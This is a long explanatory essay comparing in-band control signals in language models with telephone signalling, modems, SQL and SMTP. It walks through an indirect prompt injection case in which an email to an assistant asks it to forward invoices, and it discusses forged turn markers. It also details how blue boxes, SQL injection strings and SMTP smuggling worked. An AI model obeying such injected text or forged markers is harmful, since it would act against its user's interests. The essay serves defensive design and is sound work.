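# Should refusal and control signals share a channel with ordinary model output?

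## What refusal and control signals are and where they travel

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build assistants on such models by putting each conversation into a fixed format and training the model to write the assistant's part. The assistant also has to produce signals that steer the software around it, indicating that its turn is over, that a tool should run, that it declines a request, or that it does not know the answer. The software also sends signals, chiefly to mark who wrote each piece of text. Most of these signals travel in the same stream as the assistant's prose, the user's questions, and any web pages, files and emails the model reads.

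If refusal and control signals travel in the same stream as ordinary output, anyone who can write into that stream may be able to write the signals too. Telephone networks once had the same weakness, and callers got free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*). Designers of AI systems have to decide which signals can safely stay in the stream and which need a path that outsiders cannot reach.

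### Tokens, chat templates and reserved tokens

A model handles text as *tokens*, numbered units that each stand for a word, a piece of a word or a single character. A program called the tokenizer splits the text into these units. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the guide to a family of models from Alibaba, gives the example of "tokenization" splitting into "token" and "ization". The model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The software then picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. This process produces prose, tool calls and refusals.

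All but three of the 151,646 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary are for writing ordinary text. Those three mark the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn. They are *reserved tokens*, vocabulary entries that the developers set aside for control and that ordinary text should never produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes their meaning as structural rather than linguistic. *Control marker* is a broader term for any part of the stream meant to steer the system and not to be read as content, including tags and labels written in ordinary text.

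The *chat template* is the fixed format that turns a conversation into one token stream. A developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and the template joins them together with markers in between. Suppose a railway company sets up an assistant with the instruction "You answer questions about trains", and a passenger asks about a night train to Graz. Let OPEN stand for the reserved token that opens a turn and CLOSE for the one that closes it. In Qwen's format, leaving out the line breaks, the model receives this:

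> OPEN system You answer questions about trains. CLOSE OPEN user Is there a night train to Graz? CLOSE OPEN assistant

The stream stops there on purpose. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that without the opening of an assistant turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. With that opening, the model might write "Yes, it leaves at 22:10" and then CLOSE, at which point the serving program, the software that runs the model, stops generating. Markers differ between models, even those trained from the same base.

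The words "system", "user" and "assistant" in this stream are ordinary tokens, the same ones that would appear if the passenger typed them. They are role names only when they follow OPEN. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the writer of any passage can be identified by going back to the latest reserved token and reading the role name after it. A conventional program would apply this rule every time. A language model learns from examples, and in ordinary training conversations other cues, such as the style of a message, identify the speaker almost as well, so training on them does not single out the right rule.

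The rule also fails if outside text can turn into a reserved token. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) distinguishes the characters in a forged marker from the token number that the tokenizer assigns to them. Someone who controls a web page controls the characters, but the tokenizer and its settings determine whether those characters become the one reserved token or several ordinary tokens. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) relays AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's warning that attackers can exploit tokenizers that convert such characters into reserved tokens. Even as ordinary tokens, the characters still look like a marker, and a model may treat them as one.

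### The signals and their rightful writers

Some signals come from the application and others from the model. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, the application always sets the role of a message, while the model generates the content and the flag that ends its turn. Either may set the recipient, the tool that a message calls.

Formats differ in how the model writes its signals. Qwen places a tool call inside the assistant's turn, as a short record of the function's name and arguments between two tags. Harmony, OpenAI's format for its open-weight gpt-oss models, conveys part of the information through the token that ends a message. Its source code, OpenAI's *encoding.rs*, lists separate tokens for the plain end of a message, the end of a message after which the model has finished, and the end of a message that goes to a tool. Harmony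 also sorts the assistant's output into "channels", such as one for reasoning and one for the final answer. The system message lists the valid channels as text, as a sample conversation in the package description shows (OpenAI, 2025). These channels are labels within a single stream.

In a *refusal*, the model or its provider declines a request, usually for safety or policy reasons. In an *abstention*, the model declines to answer because it does not know or cannot tell. Both commonly take the form of plain sentences, which are easy for people to understand but hard for programs to detect. In a sample dialogue in the *Model Spec*, a car-sales assistant told to sell a car for a dollar replies "Sorry, I can't do that." In another, a recipe assistant asked about sports news replies that its expertise is in cooking and offers to find a recipe. A program that searches for "sorry" or "can't" will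 miss this second refusal. The Harmony code includes the name of a refusal token, but it returns an error for any name without a matching vocabulary entry, so the name alone does not prove that a released model can write the token.

Any of these signals can fail in three ways. *Forging* means someone without the right to send a signal produces it, or produces something the reader mistakes for it. *Suppression* means someone stops the system from sending or reading a signal when it should. *Accidental triggering* means the reader mistakes ordinary content for a signal without anyone intending it.

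Accidents tend to happen when people write about the signals themselves. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, gives the hypothetical example of someone dictating the manual for a dictation program, where "delete last word" must appear on the page without taking effect. *Little Bobby* (Carlini, 2023) describes a real case, in which Carlini asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, about an older model's tokenizer. GPT-4 produced the end-of-document token in its reply, then started writing about obesity as though a new document had begun. Carlini guessed that the serving program stopped only at the end-of-conversation token and let the end-of-document token through.

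A guard against forged turn markers can also block harmless text. In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on the forum of Sourcegraph, which makes tools for programmers, the user krzysztop reported an error caused by files that contained the text of a turn marker. The files were part of a project for learning about language models. The reply was that the block was deliberate, to protect against attack.

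| Signal | Rightful writer | Reader | Harm if forged | Harm if suppressed | Harm if triggered by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and turn boundaries | The application, through the chat template | The model | An outsider's text gains the authority of the user or developer | Texts by two parties run together as one message | A document about chat formats splits in two, or a filter rejects it |
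| End of the assistant's turn | The model | The serving program | The reply stops early, perhaps before a warning | The model runs on, writes the user's next message or takes further actions | An answer that mentions the marker breaks off |
| Tool call | The model | The application that runs the tool | An action takes place that nobody entitled to it wanted | An action the user asked for does not happen | A call meant as an example runs for real |
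| Refusal | The model or its provider | The user and the application | A legitimate request fails, or a log shows a refusal that never occurred | A request that should fail goes through | A program counts a refusal in a quotation or a story as a real one |
| Abstention | The model | The user and the application | An answerable question comes back unanswered | A guess passes for knowledge | A character's "I don't know" counts as the model's own |

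The column of rightful writers simplifies actual practice. The *Model Spec* lets developers submit assistant messages that the model never generated, and Hugging Face documents "prefilling", in which the caller writes the beginning of a reply and the model continues from there. Callers may have good reasons for this, such as making sure that an answer starts in the right format. But the model may not have written an earlier refusal or promise that appears in the assistant's name. The *Model Spec* gives assistant messages no authority as instructions, the same standing as tool outputs.

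### Decision, encoding and delivery

An *in-band signal* is a control signal that travels in the same channel as the content it controls. An *out-of-band signal* travels in a channel that the content cannot change. A separate field that copies its value from the text of a reply has no advantage over an in-band signal, because the text still determines the value.

A signal passes through three stages, and it can be in-band at one and out-of-band at another. The *decision* is whatever determines the signal. *Encoding* is how the system writes it down, for instance as a sentence, a reserved token or a value in a field. *Delivery* is the route it takes to the program that acts on it.

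Imagine a bank whose chat assistant helps customers with transfers. A small conventional program compares the amount on the transfer form with the customer's limit in the bank's records. Nothing a customer types into the chat can change the limit, so the decision is out-of-band. The program passes its result to the language model, which writes a polite reply containing the word DECLINED. The bank's app searches each reply for that word and locks the transfer button if it finds it. Encoding and delivery are therefore in-band, and both can fail even when the limit check works. A customer who asks what DECLINED means locks the button by accident, because the reply repeats the word. If a customer who is over the limit asks for all replies in French, the refusal may not contain DECLINED, and the button stays unlocked.

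The bank could fix this by letting the checking program lock the button directly. In the reverse arrangement, the language model reads the whole chat and decides whether the transfer may go ahead, and the server reports the verdict in a response field that no customer can edit. Delivery is now out-of-band, but if a customer talks the model into a different verdict, the server will report that verdict unaltered.

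Deciding on a request requires reading its content in some form. The limit check reads a number and compares it with another number. A language model reads text, which arrives in the same stream as the model's own instructions and can contain instructions too.

### A stranger's request in the mailbox

An assistant might have one tool for reading email and another for sending it. Its user, Maria, asks it to answer any of the morning's messages that need a reply. In one message, a stranger asks whether Maria is free on Thursday and adds that her assistant should forward him last month's invoices. The assistant should answer the question about Thursday and decline to send the invoices.

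The stranger's words reach the model as the result of a tool call. Qwen's template treats tool results as special user messages, so his text appears in a turn labelled "user", and a pair of tags distinguishes it from Maria's own. Under the *Model Spec*, instructions in tool results have no authority unless someone with authority has delegated it to them. Maria's request makes this slightly less clear, since she did ask the assistant to deal with her mail. CERT.at describes a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the words "please handle this". He meant that the secretary should check it, but the secretary took it as an order to do what the email demanded.

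If the assistant sends the invoices, the stranger has carried out a *prompt injection* by hiding instructions in content that a model reads and then follows. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C notes that this variety is usually called *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that it later processes. He explains that models are vulnerable because they only predict the next token and have no separate internal categories for data and instructions. An attacker therefore doesn't need to forge a marker, and a polite sentence may be enough.

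A forged marker could still help the stranger, who might imitate the marks that close a tool result and open a user's turn, then add the order to forward the invoices so that it seems to come from Maria. The boundary can also disappear if the application carelessly pastes the email straight into her message. A colleague who writes to her about chat templates could accidentally cause the same confusion. The end of the turn matters because Maria may never read the sentence about the invoices if the reply stops too soon, and the assistant may keep sending messages after it has finished what she asked for if the reply fails to stop.

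The tool call that forwards the invoices does the damage. It is an unusual forgery because the assistant, which is authorized to write tool calls, wrote it. The format is correct, the tool exists, and the application has no sign that anything is wrong. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an outsider induces to use its privileges for him. The assistant can also fail to make a tool call it should make, if the email leads it to leave a genuine message unanswered. Or it can trigger a call by accident, if someone has sent Maria a sample call and the assistant repeats it in working form.

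The correct refusal, by contrast, is almost invisible, because it consists only of a tool call that the assistant does not make and, ideally, a sentence to Maria. The reply as a whole is not a refusal, since it also deals with Thursday. The *Model Spec* describes a similar case, in which a user pastes an article that ends with a request to search her email for social security numbers and forward them. In the approved reply, the assistant drafts the summary she wanted, mentions the odd request and asks whether she meant it. A stranger might try to suppress such a reply by writing that Maria approved everything yesterday, or try to make the assistant refuse to summarise any of the mailbox by claiming that it holds illegal material. And if the summary quotes a shop that wrote "we can't help with that", a program that searches for such phrases will wrongly record a refusal.

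If the assistant cannot see Maria's calendar, it should abstain from saying whether she is free on Thursday and tell her that it does not know. An email that adds "just confirm, she is always free on Thursdays" could prompt it to send a guess under her name instead. Conversely, a false remark that the calendar is out of date could make the assistant withhold an answer it had. A program that detects abstentions by searching for the words "I don't know" would also misclassify a message in which somebody else wrote them.

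### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which it achieves its stated goal. If a tester sends 100 emails that ask for the invoices and the assistant forwards the invoices 12 times, the rate is 12%. The rate depends heavily on the goal. For the same assistant and attack, a tester who counts every reply that offers to forward the invoices will report a higher rate than one who counts only emails that left the mailbox.

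Edelman and colleagues want to know whether models mistake an outsider for the user, so they compare the attack success rate with how often the model carries out the same task when the user asks. Suppose the assistant is wary of sending financial records to anyone, and forwards the invoices in 12 of 100 cases when the stranger asks and in 48 of 100 when Maria, the user, does. The attack success rate is 12%, but the stranger succeeds a quarter as often as Maria (12/48 = 25%). A low attack success rate may reflect general caution more than an ability to tell the two apart.

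Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, the stranger has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred emails. Real attempts may not be independent, however. A hundred copies of the same email may all fail for the same reason, while someone who rewrites the text after each failure may need far fewer emails. To measure an attack that aims to force a refusal, the tester has to start from legitimate requests and count the refusals that the attack caused.

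## How telephone networks moved signalling off the voice channel

Telephone exchanges need to signal which lines are in use, which number a caller wants and when somebody answers. On short lines, direct current in the wires could carry these signals. Long-distance circuits often had no path for direct current, because carrier systems packed many conversations onto one line by shifting each into its own band of frequencies. The Bell System, which ran most American telephone service, therefore wanted signals that could go wherever a voice could. *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) describes its solution, a single audible tone sent on the voice path.

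Some of Bell's carrier systems instead signalled at 3,700 Hz, just above the band that carried speech. Breen and Dahlbom (1960) compared the two methods in *Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching*. A tone above the voice band was immune to speech, needed fairly simple equipment and could operate during a conversation. But it took extra bandwidth and filters, and an exchange could connect a call to a circuit that could carry signals but not speech. A tone within the voice band went through the same amplifiers as speech and needed equipment only at the two ends of a circuit. If the signals got through, the voice path was working too. These advantages led Bell to design new in-band equipment for short carrier lines, where it had first used 3,700 Hz.

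### A call on a tone-signalled trunk

A *trunk* is a circuit between two exchanges that carries one call at a time. While a trunk was idle, each end sent a steady 2,600 Hz tone to the other. To claim the trunk, an exchange stopped its tone. Weaver and Newell chose this arrangement so that the line would be free of tones while people talked. The tone in each direction switched on and off independently, so the two tones together could mark each stage of a call. The table follows the sequence that Breen and Dahlbom set out.

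| Stage of the call | Tone from the caller's exchange | Tone from the far exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk idle | On | On |
| Caller's exchange takes the trunk | Off | On |
| Far exchange looks for a free device to receive the number | Off | Off |
| Device ready | Off | On |
| Caller's exchange sends the number | Off, with digit tones in its place | On |
| Called telephone rings | Off | On |
| Somebody answers | Off | Off |
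| Both sides have hung up | On | On |

Older exchanges received the number as pulses of the 2,600 Hz tone, with three pulses for a 3. Newer ones used *multi-frequency* signalling, in which each digit was a short burst of two tones chosen from five. The digit 1, for example, was 700 Hz and 900 Hz together. Pairs that included a sixth tone, at 1,700 Hz, marked the start and end of the number. The receiver rejected a digit unless it detected exactly two tones.

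The tone from the far exchange also controlled billing. It stopped when somebody answered, which signalled the caller's exchange to start charging for the call.

### How a caller could free a trunk and route a new call

Any sound a telephone's microphone picked up could reach the trunk, including a 2,600 Hz tone. From the 1960s, some callers exploited this with a *blue box*, a small device that played the network's signalling tones into the mouthpiece.

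Suppose someone in Boston dials a toll-free number in Chicago. The Boston exchange takes a trunk and sends the digits. While the telephone in Chicago rings, the caller plays a 2,600 Hz tone. The Chicago exchange treats this tone as the signal that Boston has released the trunk, so it drops the call. The Boston exchange keeps the call open because the caller's telephone is still off the hook and Boston's receiver monitors only the tone from Chicago.

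When the caller stops the tone, Chicago's equipment responds as it would to any new call and connects a device to receive a number. The caller plays the start signal, the digits of any number in the network and the end signal, and Chicago's equipment routes the call to that number. When somebody answers, Chicago's tone stops, and Boston's equipment records an answered call to the toll-free number.

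The Boston exchange correctly detected that the caller was still on the line from the direct current in the caller's own wires. The caller forged the signal sent from Boston to Chicago. The Chicago exchange responded to a tone, and nothing in the tone indicated whether the Boston exchange or the caller had produced it.

Secrecy did not protect the network either, because Weaver and Newell had published how the 2,600 Hz tone worked, and Breen and Dahlbom's article gave the frequencies for the digits. AT&T, Bell's parent company, seized its first blue box in about 1962.

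### Talk-off and guard circuits

Bell's engineers had always known that the tone might occur in ordinary speech. A voice with enough energy near 2,600 Hz could trigger the receiver and cut off the call. Engineers called this accidental triggering *talk-off*.

Weaver and Newell's main defence was a *guard circuit*. The receiver split incoming sound into a narrow band around 2,600 Hz and nearly everything else in the voice range. Energy in the narrow band produced a voltage that tended to operate the receiver, and energy elsewhere produced an opposing voltage. Speech usually contains many frequencies at once, so the opposing voltage was normally larger, and the receiver did not operate. During a conversation, the receiver also did not respond to tones shorter than about 50 milliseconds.

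The signal's frequency also affected how often speech imitated it. An earlier version of the system used 1,600 Hz because emergency wartime circuits cut off everything above about 1,750 Hz. To compare frequencies, Weaver and Newell connected test receivers in New York to working trunks to cities such as Boston, Toronto and Miami. They tested five frequencies from 800 to 2,600 Hz, most of them on about 20,000 calls, and found that false signals became much rarer as the frequency rose. The 1,600 Hz receiver needed a stronger guard and a longer minimum tone to compensate for its lower frequency. The 2,600 Hz unit was half the size and cost less than half as much.

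Receivers still sometimes operated by accident. In one series of observations with 2,600 Hz receivers, Weaver and Newell recorded 69 false operations. They attributed 48 to speech, 10 to faults such as a circuit oscillating by itself, and two to adults whistling. In their tests at 2,600 Hz, the long "e" in "feet" caused over 90 per cent of the imitations of the signal. This vowel can have a strong high-frequency component and very little energy between 500 and 2,000 Hz, where the guard was effective. Across all the frequencies tested, women's voices produced nearly all the imitations by speech.

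A stronger guard reduces talk-off, but one that is too strong suppresses genuine signals, because line noise opposes the receiver in the same way as speech. Weaver and Newell settled on a guard ratio of 6 to 10 decibels, which measures the strength of the guard relative to the signal.

None of this could stop a blue box. A pure tone has almost no energy at other frequencies, so the guard circuit has almost nothing to detect, and a caller can hold the tone for as long as the receiver requires. Weaver and Newell listed the two whistles alongside circuit faults and did not consider that someone might whistle on purpose. Their tests measured how often ordinary callers would produce the signal by chance, which has little bearing on how easily a caller could produce it deliberately.

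### Why filters and more complex tones did not end the abuse

Bell's receivers contained a filter that removed 2,600 Hz to stop the tone from continuing into the next trunk and disturbing the signalling there. But it switched in only after the tone had arrived, so a short burst got through first. Breen and Dahlbom note that the path contained no such filter during a conversation. Permanent filters between customers and trunks would have removed part of everybody's speech and required new equipment across the whole network.

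Bell could put filters on individual suspects' lines, but it first had to identify the suspects. Its security staff searched billing records for unusual activity, such as very long calls to toll-free numbers. In a 1975 case, the Pacific Telephone Company attached a counter to one customer's line to register each 2,600 Hz burst, and a tape recorder that started whenever one occurred. Such equipment could produce evidence for a trial, but a caller who used a different pay phone each time was much harder to catch.

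Callers could also imitate more complex tones. Signalling System No. 5, which the international telephone standards committee CCITT adopted after studies between 1960 and 1964, served undersea cables and later satellites. It used 2,400 and 2,600 Hz, separately or together, and each signal continued until the other end acknowledged it. Speech would rarely produce such a sequence, but a caller could generate it with two oscillators. In the early 1990s, people in Europe were still making free international calls with home-computer programs that played the tones.

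The digit tones had even less protection. According to *Pushbutton Calling with a Two-Group Voice Frequency Code* (Schenker, 1960), Bell had not designed them to minimise talk-off. The rule that each digit must contain exactly two tones caught digits that noise had damaged, but a blue box passed the check by playing the right two tones.

### The move to a common channel

Ritchie and Menard (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, introduced a set of papers on Bell's replacement for tone signalling. They write that the old method was slow, could convey few kinds of signal, was open to interference and fraud, and needed costly equipment at both ends of every trunk. One form of interference arose because silence marked a trunk as busy. When a carrier system failed, the tones on all its trunks stopped at once, and the exchanges received what looked like a flood of new calls.

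In *common-channel signalling*, a data link between the computers that control the exchanges carries the signals for many trunks but no customers' conversations. To set up a call, the first exchange sends a message that identifies the trunk and gives the number. In an example from Bell's engineers, a ten-digit call takes five units of 28 bits each, which a link at 2,400 bits per second transmits in about 0.06 seconds. Further messages report when the number is complete, when somebody answers and when each side hangs up. A caller can still play a 2,600 Hz tone into the telephone, but the far exchange treats it as ordinary sound, not as a signal.

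Signalling off the voice channel was much older than the blue box. In 1922 Bell began a commercial trial of shared signalling circuits between New York and Philadelphia, using mechanical devices that combined the signals for 30 trunks on one telegraph circuit. Bell made the system standard in 1924 and kept it running between the two cities through the 1940s. The system did not spread far, because the machinery was expensive to maintain and few routes had enough trunks to justify it, and in the 1940s Bell turned to signalling with tones.

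Electronic exchanges revived the idea in the early 1960s. Some CCITT participants favoured conventional tones, while others, including AT&T, favoured a common channel. They compromised by agreeing to study a mixed system that kept the digits in the voice band, but then decided to move all the signals to the data link. The CCITT approved the specification of System No. 6 in October 1968. Eleven telephone administrations and companies took part in field trials, and a final version followed in 1972. Bell's domestic variant linked its first two exchanges, in Madison and Chicago, in May 1976.

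Bell had recognised the limits of tone signalling for years, but it had invested heavily in equipment that suited tones. Breen and Dahlbom observed in 1960 that a company can rarely justify abandoning its existing plant to give a new system an environment to itself. Common-channel signalling also required computer-controlled exchanges, and many of Bell's were electromechanical. Factory capacity and capital limited conversions of one important older type to about 30 a year.

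Converting an exchange brought little benefit at first, because a trunk could use the new method only if the exchanges at both ends had it. If ten exchanges had a direct route between every pair, converting three of them (30 per cent) would convert only three of the 45 routes (7 per cent). In 1978 Ritchie and Menard expected the new signalling to reach about 80 per cent of the trunks between long-distance exchanges by 1985.

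According to the papers in the journal issue, Bell would have to pay to convert older exchanges and build a new signalling network with 20 relay points. But it would no longer have to buy tone equipment for both ends of each converted trunk, and its planners expected a net saving in capital and more revenue from new services. A typical long-distance call would take one or two seconds to set up instead of about ten. These benefits made a strong case for conversion even without the problem of fraud, and they may be the main reason it happened.

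The engineers promised that fraudulent manipulation of the network would end once every part of it used the common channel. Until then, a blue box still worked on any tone-signalled trunk a caller could reach. Such trunks became rare in the United States during the 1980s.

The separation also created two problems that in-band signalling had avoided. First, a call could now complete its signalling even if its voice trunk carried no sound, so Bell's exchanges tested the voice path on every call by sending a 2,010 Hz tone along it and measuring what came back. Second, the failure of one signalling link could affect up to 1,500 trunks. Bell therefore gave each exchange links to two separate relay points, either of which could carry the full load, and added spares. It aimed for no more than one interruption longer than two minutes in ten years.

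### Keypad tones stayed in the voice band

Bell kept some control tones on the voice channel, including the audible tones that pushbutton telephones use to signal to the exchange. According to Schenker, an earlier design had combined tones with a change in the direct current that the telephone drew. The change in current would have helped to tell a button from a voice, but it could reach only the local exchange. Bell used tones alone because they could reach any telephone or machine at the other end of an established call, so a customer could use the same buttons to control a distant device.

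Schenker still had to keep the receiver from mistaking speech for signalling tones. Each button produces one tone from a lower-frequency group and one from a higher-frequency group. A sustained vowel contains frequencies in simple ratios such as 2:3 or 3:4, so he chose pairs that avoid most of these ratios. The receiver compares each tone with the rest of the sound and rejects it if too much other energy is present. Pressing a button also disables the microphone, so speech cannot interfere with the tones.

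Forging keypad tones hardly matters, because callers are entitled to dial from their own lines. Someone who imitates the tones with a tape recorder gets the same call as if they had pressed the buttons, and is billed for it. The exchange receives the digits and then generates its own signals for the trunk. A blue box, by contrast, let the customer produce signals that only an exchange or an operator was entitled to send.

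### System No. 7 and the missing check on the writer

The CCITT approved the first specification of Signalling System No. 7 in 1980. It was better suited to digital networks than No. 6, and telephone companies around the world adopted it. Mobile operators also came to use it to send information about their subscribers, such as which network is serving a phone and should receive its text messages.

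System No. 7, like No. 6 before it, protects messages against noise. Each unit in No. 6 carried eight check bits, and if they did not match the rest of the unit, the receiving exchange had the message sent again. But anyone able to write to the link can calculate correct check bits. Preventing forgery depended on keeping outsiders off the link, which was reasonable while a few established telephone companies controlled it. As more operators joined and some sold access to others, a network could receive a well-formed instruction about its own subscriber from a company with no legitimate reason to send it.

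Criminals used this weakness against bank customers in Germany in January 2017. They already had the victims' banking passwords and mobile numbers, but the banks confirmed each transfer with a one-time code sent by text message. The criminals sent System No. 7 messages through a foreign operator's network to redirect the victims' texts. They then logged in, ordered transfers and received the codes. O2-Telefónica, the victims' mobile operator, confirmed the attack to the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that May and said it had blocked the foreign operator.

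The forgery did not involve the victims' telephones, and no sound on a voice line could have caused it. System No. 7 had closed the path that blue boxes used, but a party with access to the signalling network could still send commands about other companies' customers.

### Rules for telephone networks

This history supports six design rules for telephone networks. Telephone exchanges, unlike language models, respond only to a short, fixed list of signals.

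1. If customers could gain by forging a signal, carry it on a path that their telephones cannot reach.
2. Test separately for accidents and for forgery. Thousands of ordinary calls can establish a rate of talk-off, but only someone who is trying to imitate the signal can show how hard it is to forge.
3. Leave a signal in the voice band if the customer on that line is entitled to send it and bears the cost, and design its tones so that speech rarely produces them.
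4. During a changeover, assume that forgery remains possible on every route that still includes a tone-signalled trunk.
5. When signals leave the voice path, test that path separately and provide a second route for the signals.
6. On the separate channel, verify which network sent each message and whether that network may give that instruction about that subscriber.

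## How text protocols keep commands apart from data, and what carries over

Computers that exchange text have often sent commands and content over the same channel, as Bell did on its trunks. A *parser*, the part of a program that splits incoming text by fixed rules, must then work out which characters are commands. Modems, databases, mail servers and terminals have all executed an outsider's text as a command, and engineers fixed each one differently.

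### Modems that hung up in mid-sentence

A modem lets a computer send data over a telephone line. In the design that the company Hayes made popular, the computer uses one connection for both data and commands to the modem, such as to dial or hang up. The modem therefore has two modes. In data mode it transmits every character it receives, and in command mode it treats the characters as instructions. To return to command mode, the computer sends an *escape sequence*, usually three plus signs.

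Three plus signs can also occur in a file. Random bytes contain any given three-character string about once in every 17 million positions, and a file containing the modem's manual is certain to include this one. Heatherington (1985) added a *guard time* in *Modem with improved escape sequence mechanism*, a patent granted to Hayes. The modem switches to command mode only if it receives nothing for one second, then the escape string, then nothing for another second. A file that contains the string will almost never be sent with pauses that long on both sides of it.

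Some rival manufacturers left the pause out, and by 1998 people were using the omission to disconnect strangers from the internet. A modem accepts commands only from its own computer, so the attacker has to get that computer to send the string. Schau (1998), in *1+2=3, +++ATH0=Old school DoS*, described connecting to the victim's file server and giving "+++ATH0" as a user name, where ATH0 is the command to hang up. The server replies that it needs a password for +++ATH0, and the modem hangs up as the reply passes through it. A ping containing the string had the same effect, because the reply to a ping repeats the data it carried. NVD's *CVE-1999-1228* (1998), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, also lists email subject lines and chat commands as ways to send the string.

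Glass (1998) replied to Schau on the same mailing list that the manufacturers had dropped the pause to avoid Hayes's patent. Hayes retaliated by putting "+++ATH0" at the top of its press releases, presumably to make rival modems look unreliable.

The US Robotics modems that Schau tested were immune because they required the guard-time pause. An outsider could choose the characters in the victim's reply but not their timing, since the networking software always sent more data straight after them. Heatherington had designed the guard time to prevent accidents, but it also stopped this forgery, whereas Bell's guard circuits never stopped blue boxes. A program on the victim's own computer could still defeat the guard time by waiting a second.

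Users could also disable the escape string, and the computer could still hang up by changing the voltage on a separate wire in the modem cable, which no character in a file can affect. *Escape Methods for Modem Communications* (Gunn, 1995) describes an intermediate method that starts with a "break", a signal that holds the data wire in one state for longer than any character lasts. Gunn calls this an out-of-band escape. The break shares a wire with the data, but no sequence of characters can produce it, and reserved tokens depend on the same idea.

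### One database query, before and after

Applications usually query databases in SQL, a language that combines commands and values in a single piece of text. Suppose a website lets customers search their own invoices by supplier. When a customer called Tom searches, the application pastes his search text into this query:

```
SELECT number, amount FROM invoices
WHERE owner = 'tom' AND supplier = '[search text]'
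```

The apostrophes mark where each value starts and ends. A search for Alpina works, but a search for O'Brien fails because the database treats the apostrophe in the name as a control character. It takes "O" as the whole value and cannot interpret the rest.

He can also do it on purpose. If he types `' OR 'a' = 'a` into the search box, the second line becomes:

```
WHERE owner = 'tom' AND supplier = '' OR 'a' = 'a'
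```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition accepts a row if it belongs to Tom and has an empty supplier name, or if "a" equals "a". Since "a" always equals "a", Tom receives every customer's invoices through what is called *SQL injection*.

One repair is *escaping*, which rewrites special characters so that the parser treats them as content. In SQL the application can double every apostrophe in the search text:

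```
WHERE owner = 'tom' AND supplier = ''' OR ''a'' = ''a'
```

The database reads each doubled apostrophe as a single literal one, so all of Tom's text stays inside the value. But the escaping has to match exactly how this database reads text. Some databases also treat a backslash as an escape character. If Tom's text starts with a backslash and an apostrophe, doubling the apostrophe gives `\''`. Such a database reads the first two characters as a literal apostrophe and the third as the end of the value, so it reads the rest of Tom's text as SQL. Escaping apostrophes also doesn't protect numbers, since numbers in SQL have no apostrophes around them. Where the application expects an invoice number, Tom can type `5 OR 1=1`.

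A *parameterised query* avoids the problem by never combining the two. The application sends the query with placeholders, and the values separately:

```
SELECT number, amount FROM invoices
WHERE owner = ? AND supplier = ?

value 1:  tom
value 2:  ' OR 'a' = 'a
```

The database parses the query and fixes its structure, two comparisons joined by AND, before it uses the values. It then looks for a supplier whose name is literally `' OR 'a' = 'a`, finds none, and returns nothing. Searches for O'Brien now work too.

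Parameters can stand only for values, so if customers may choose which column to sort by, the application has to pick the column name from a fixed list. Some programming libraries also imitate parameters by escaping the values and pasting them into the query, so they again depend on matching rules. Still, parameters have largely worked. David C, the British security official who compared language models to confused deputies, writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of data leaks led to safer defaults.

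### Two mail servers and one full stop

Mail servers pass messages to each other with the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The sending server gives commands that name the sender and the recipient, then transmits the message over the same connection. A line containing only a full stop ends the message. If the message itself contains such a line, the sending server escapes it by adding a second full stop, which the receiving server removes.

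The standard requires every line to end with two characters, a carriage return (CR) and a line feed (LF). Venema explains in *SMTP Smuggling* that Sendmail, an early mail program, also accepted a line feed alone. Other programs, including his own Postfix, did the same so they would work with software that relied on it.

SEC Consult's *SMTP Smuggling* (2023) describes how the security researcher Timo Longin turned this tolerance of irregular line endings into an attack. He opened accounts with 12 mail providers, sent messages containing irregular line endings and examined what arrived. The German provider GMX did not treat LF, full stop, CR, LF as the end of a message, so it passed the sequence on unchanged. Fastmail's server did, so it treated whatever Longin wrote after the sequence as commands. He used them to deliver a second email from admin@gmx.net, an address he had no right to use.

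Fastmail checked the forged email's origin and accepted it. The check compares the sending server's network address with a list that the domain's owner publishes, and GMX's server really had sent the email. Longin could also send email as admin@web.de, since web.de's list included the same GMX server. The check authenticated the connecting server, and Longin's commands passed because they arrived over that server's connection.

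Venema's fix makes Postfix accept only the full standard sequence as the end of a message. Postfix still accepts lone line feeds elsewhere as normal line endings, because many legitimate programs send them. By default, it also exempts computers on the operator's own network from the rule. Cisco, whose mail product had a similar weakness, told SEC Consult that the behaviour was a feature, and kept its default settings.

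SMTP can also end a message without a marker. *SMTP Service Extensions for Transmission of Large and Binary MIME Messages* (Vaudreuil, 2000) introduced the command BDAT, which states the exact number of bytes that follow. The aim was speed, since the receiver no longer has to search a large message for its end. A full stop inside the message also has no effect. But if the count is too small, the receiver reads the rest of the message as commands, and if the count is too large, the receiver reads the next command as part of the message.

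Venema's temporary workaround switched BDAT off, because an attacker who had already ended one message early with a forged full stop could use BDAT among the smuggled commands. A declared length protects only the text it counts. It also fails when a request indicates its length in two conflicting ways and two servers in a row each follow a different one, as in the attacks on web servers that gave Longin his idea.

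### Text that controls the screen it appears on

A terminal is a window, originally a screen and keyboard, in which people type commands to a computer and read the results. Programs control its colours, cursor and title with *terminal escape sequences*, which begin with an escape character. The terminal cannot distinguish a sequence that a program sends as a command from one that it copies from a file.

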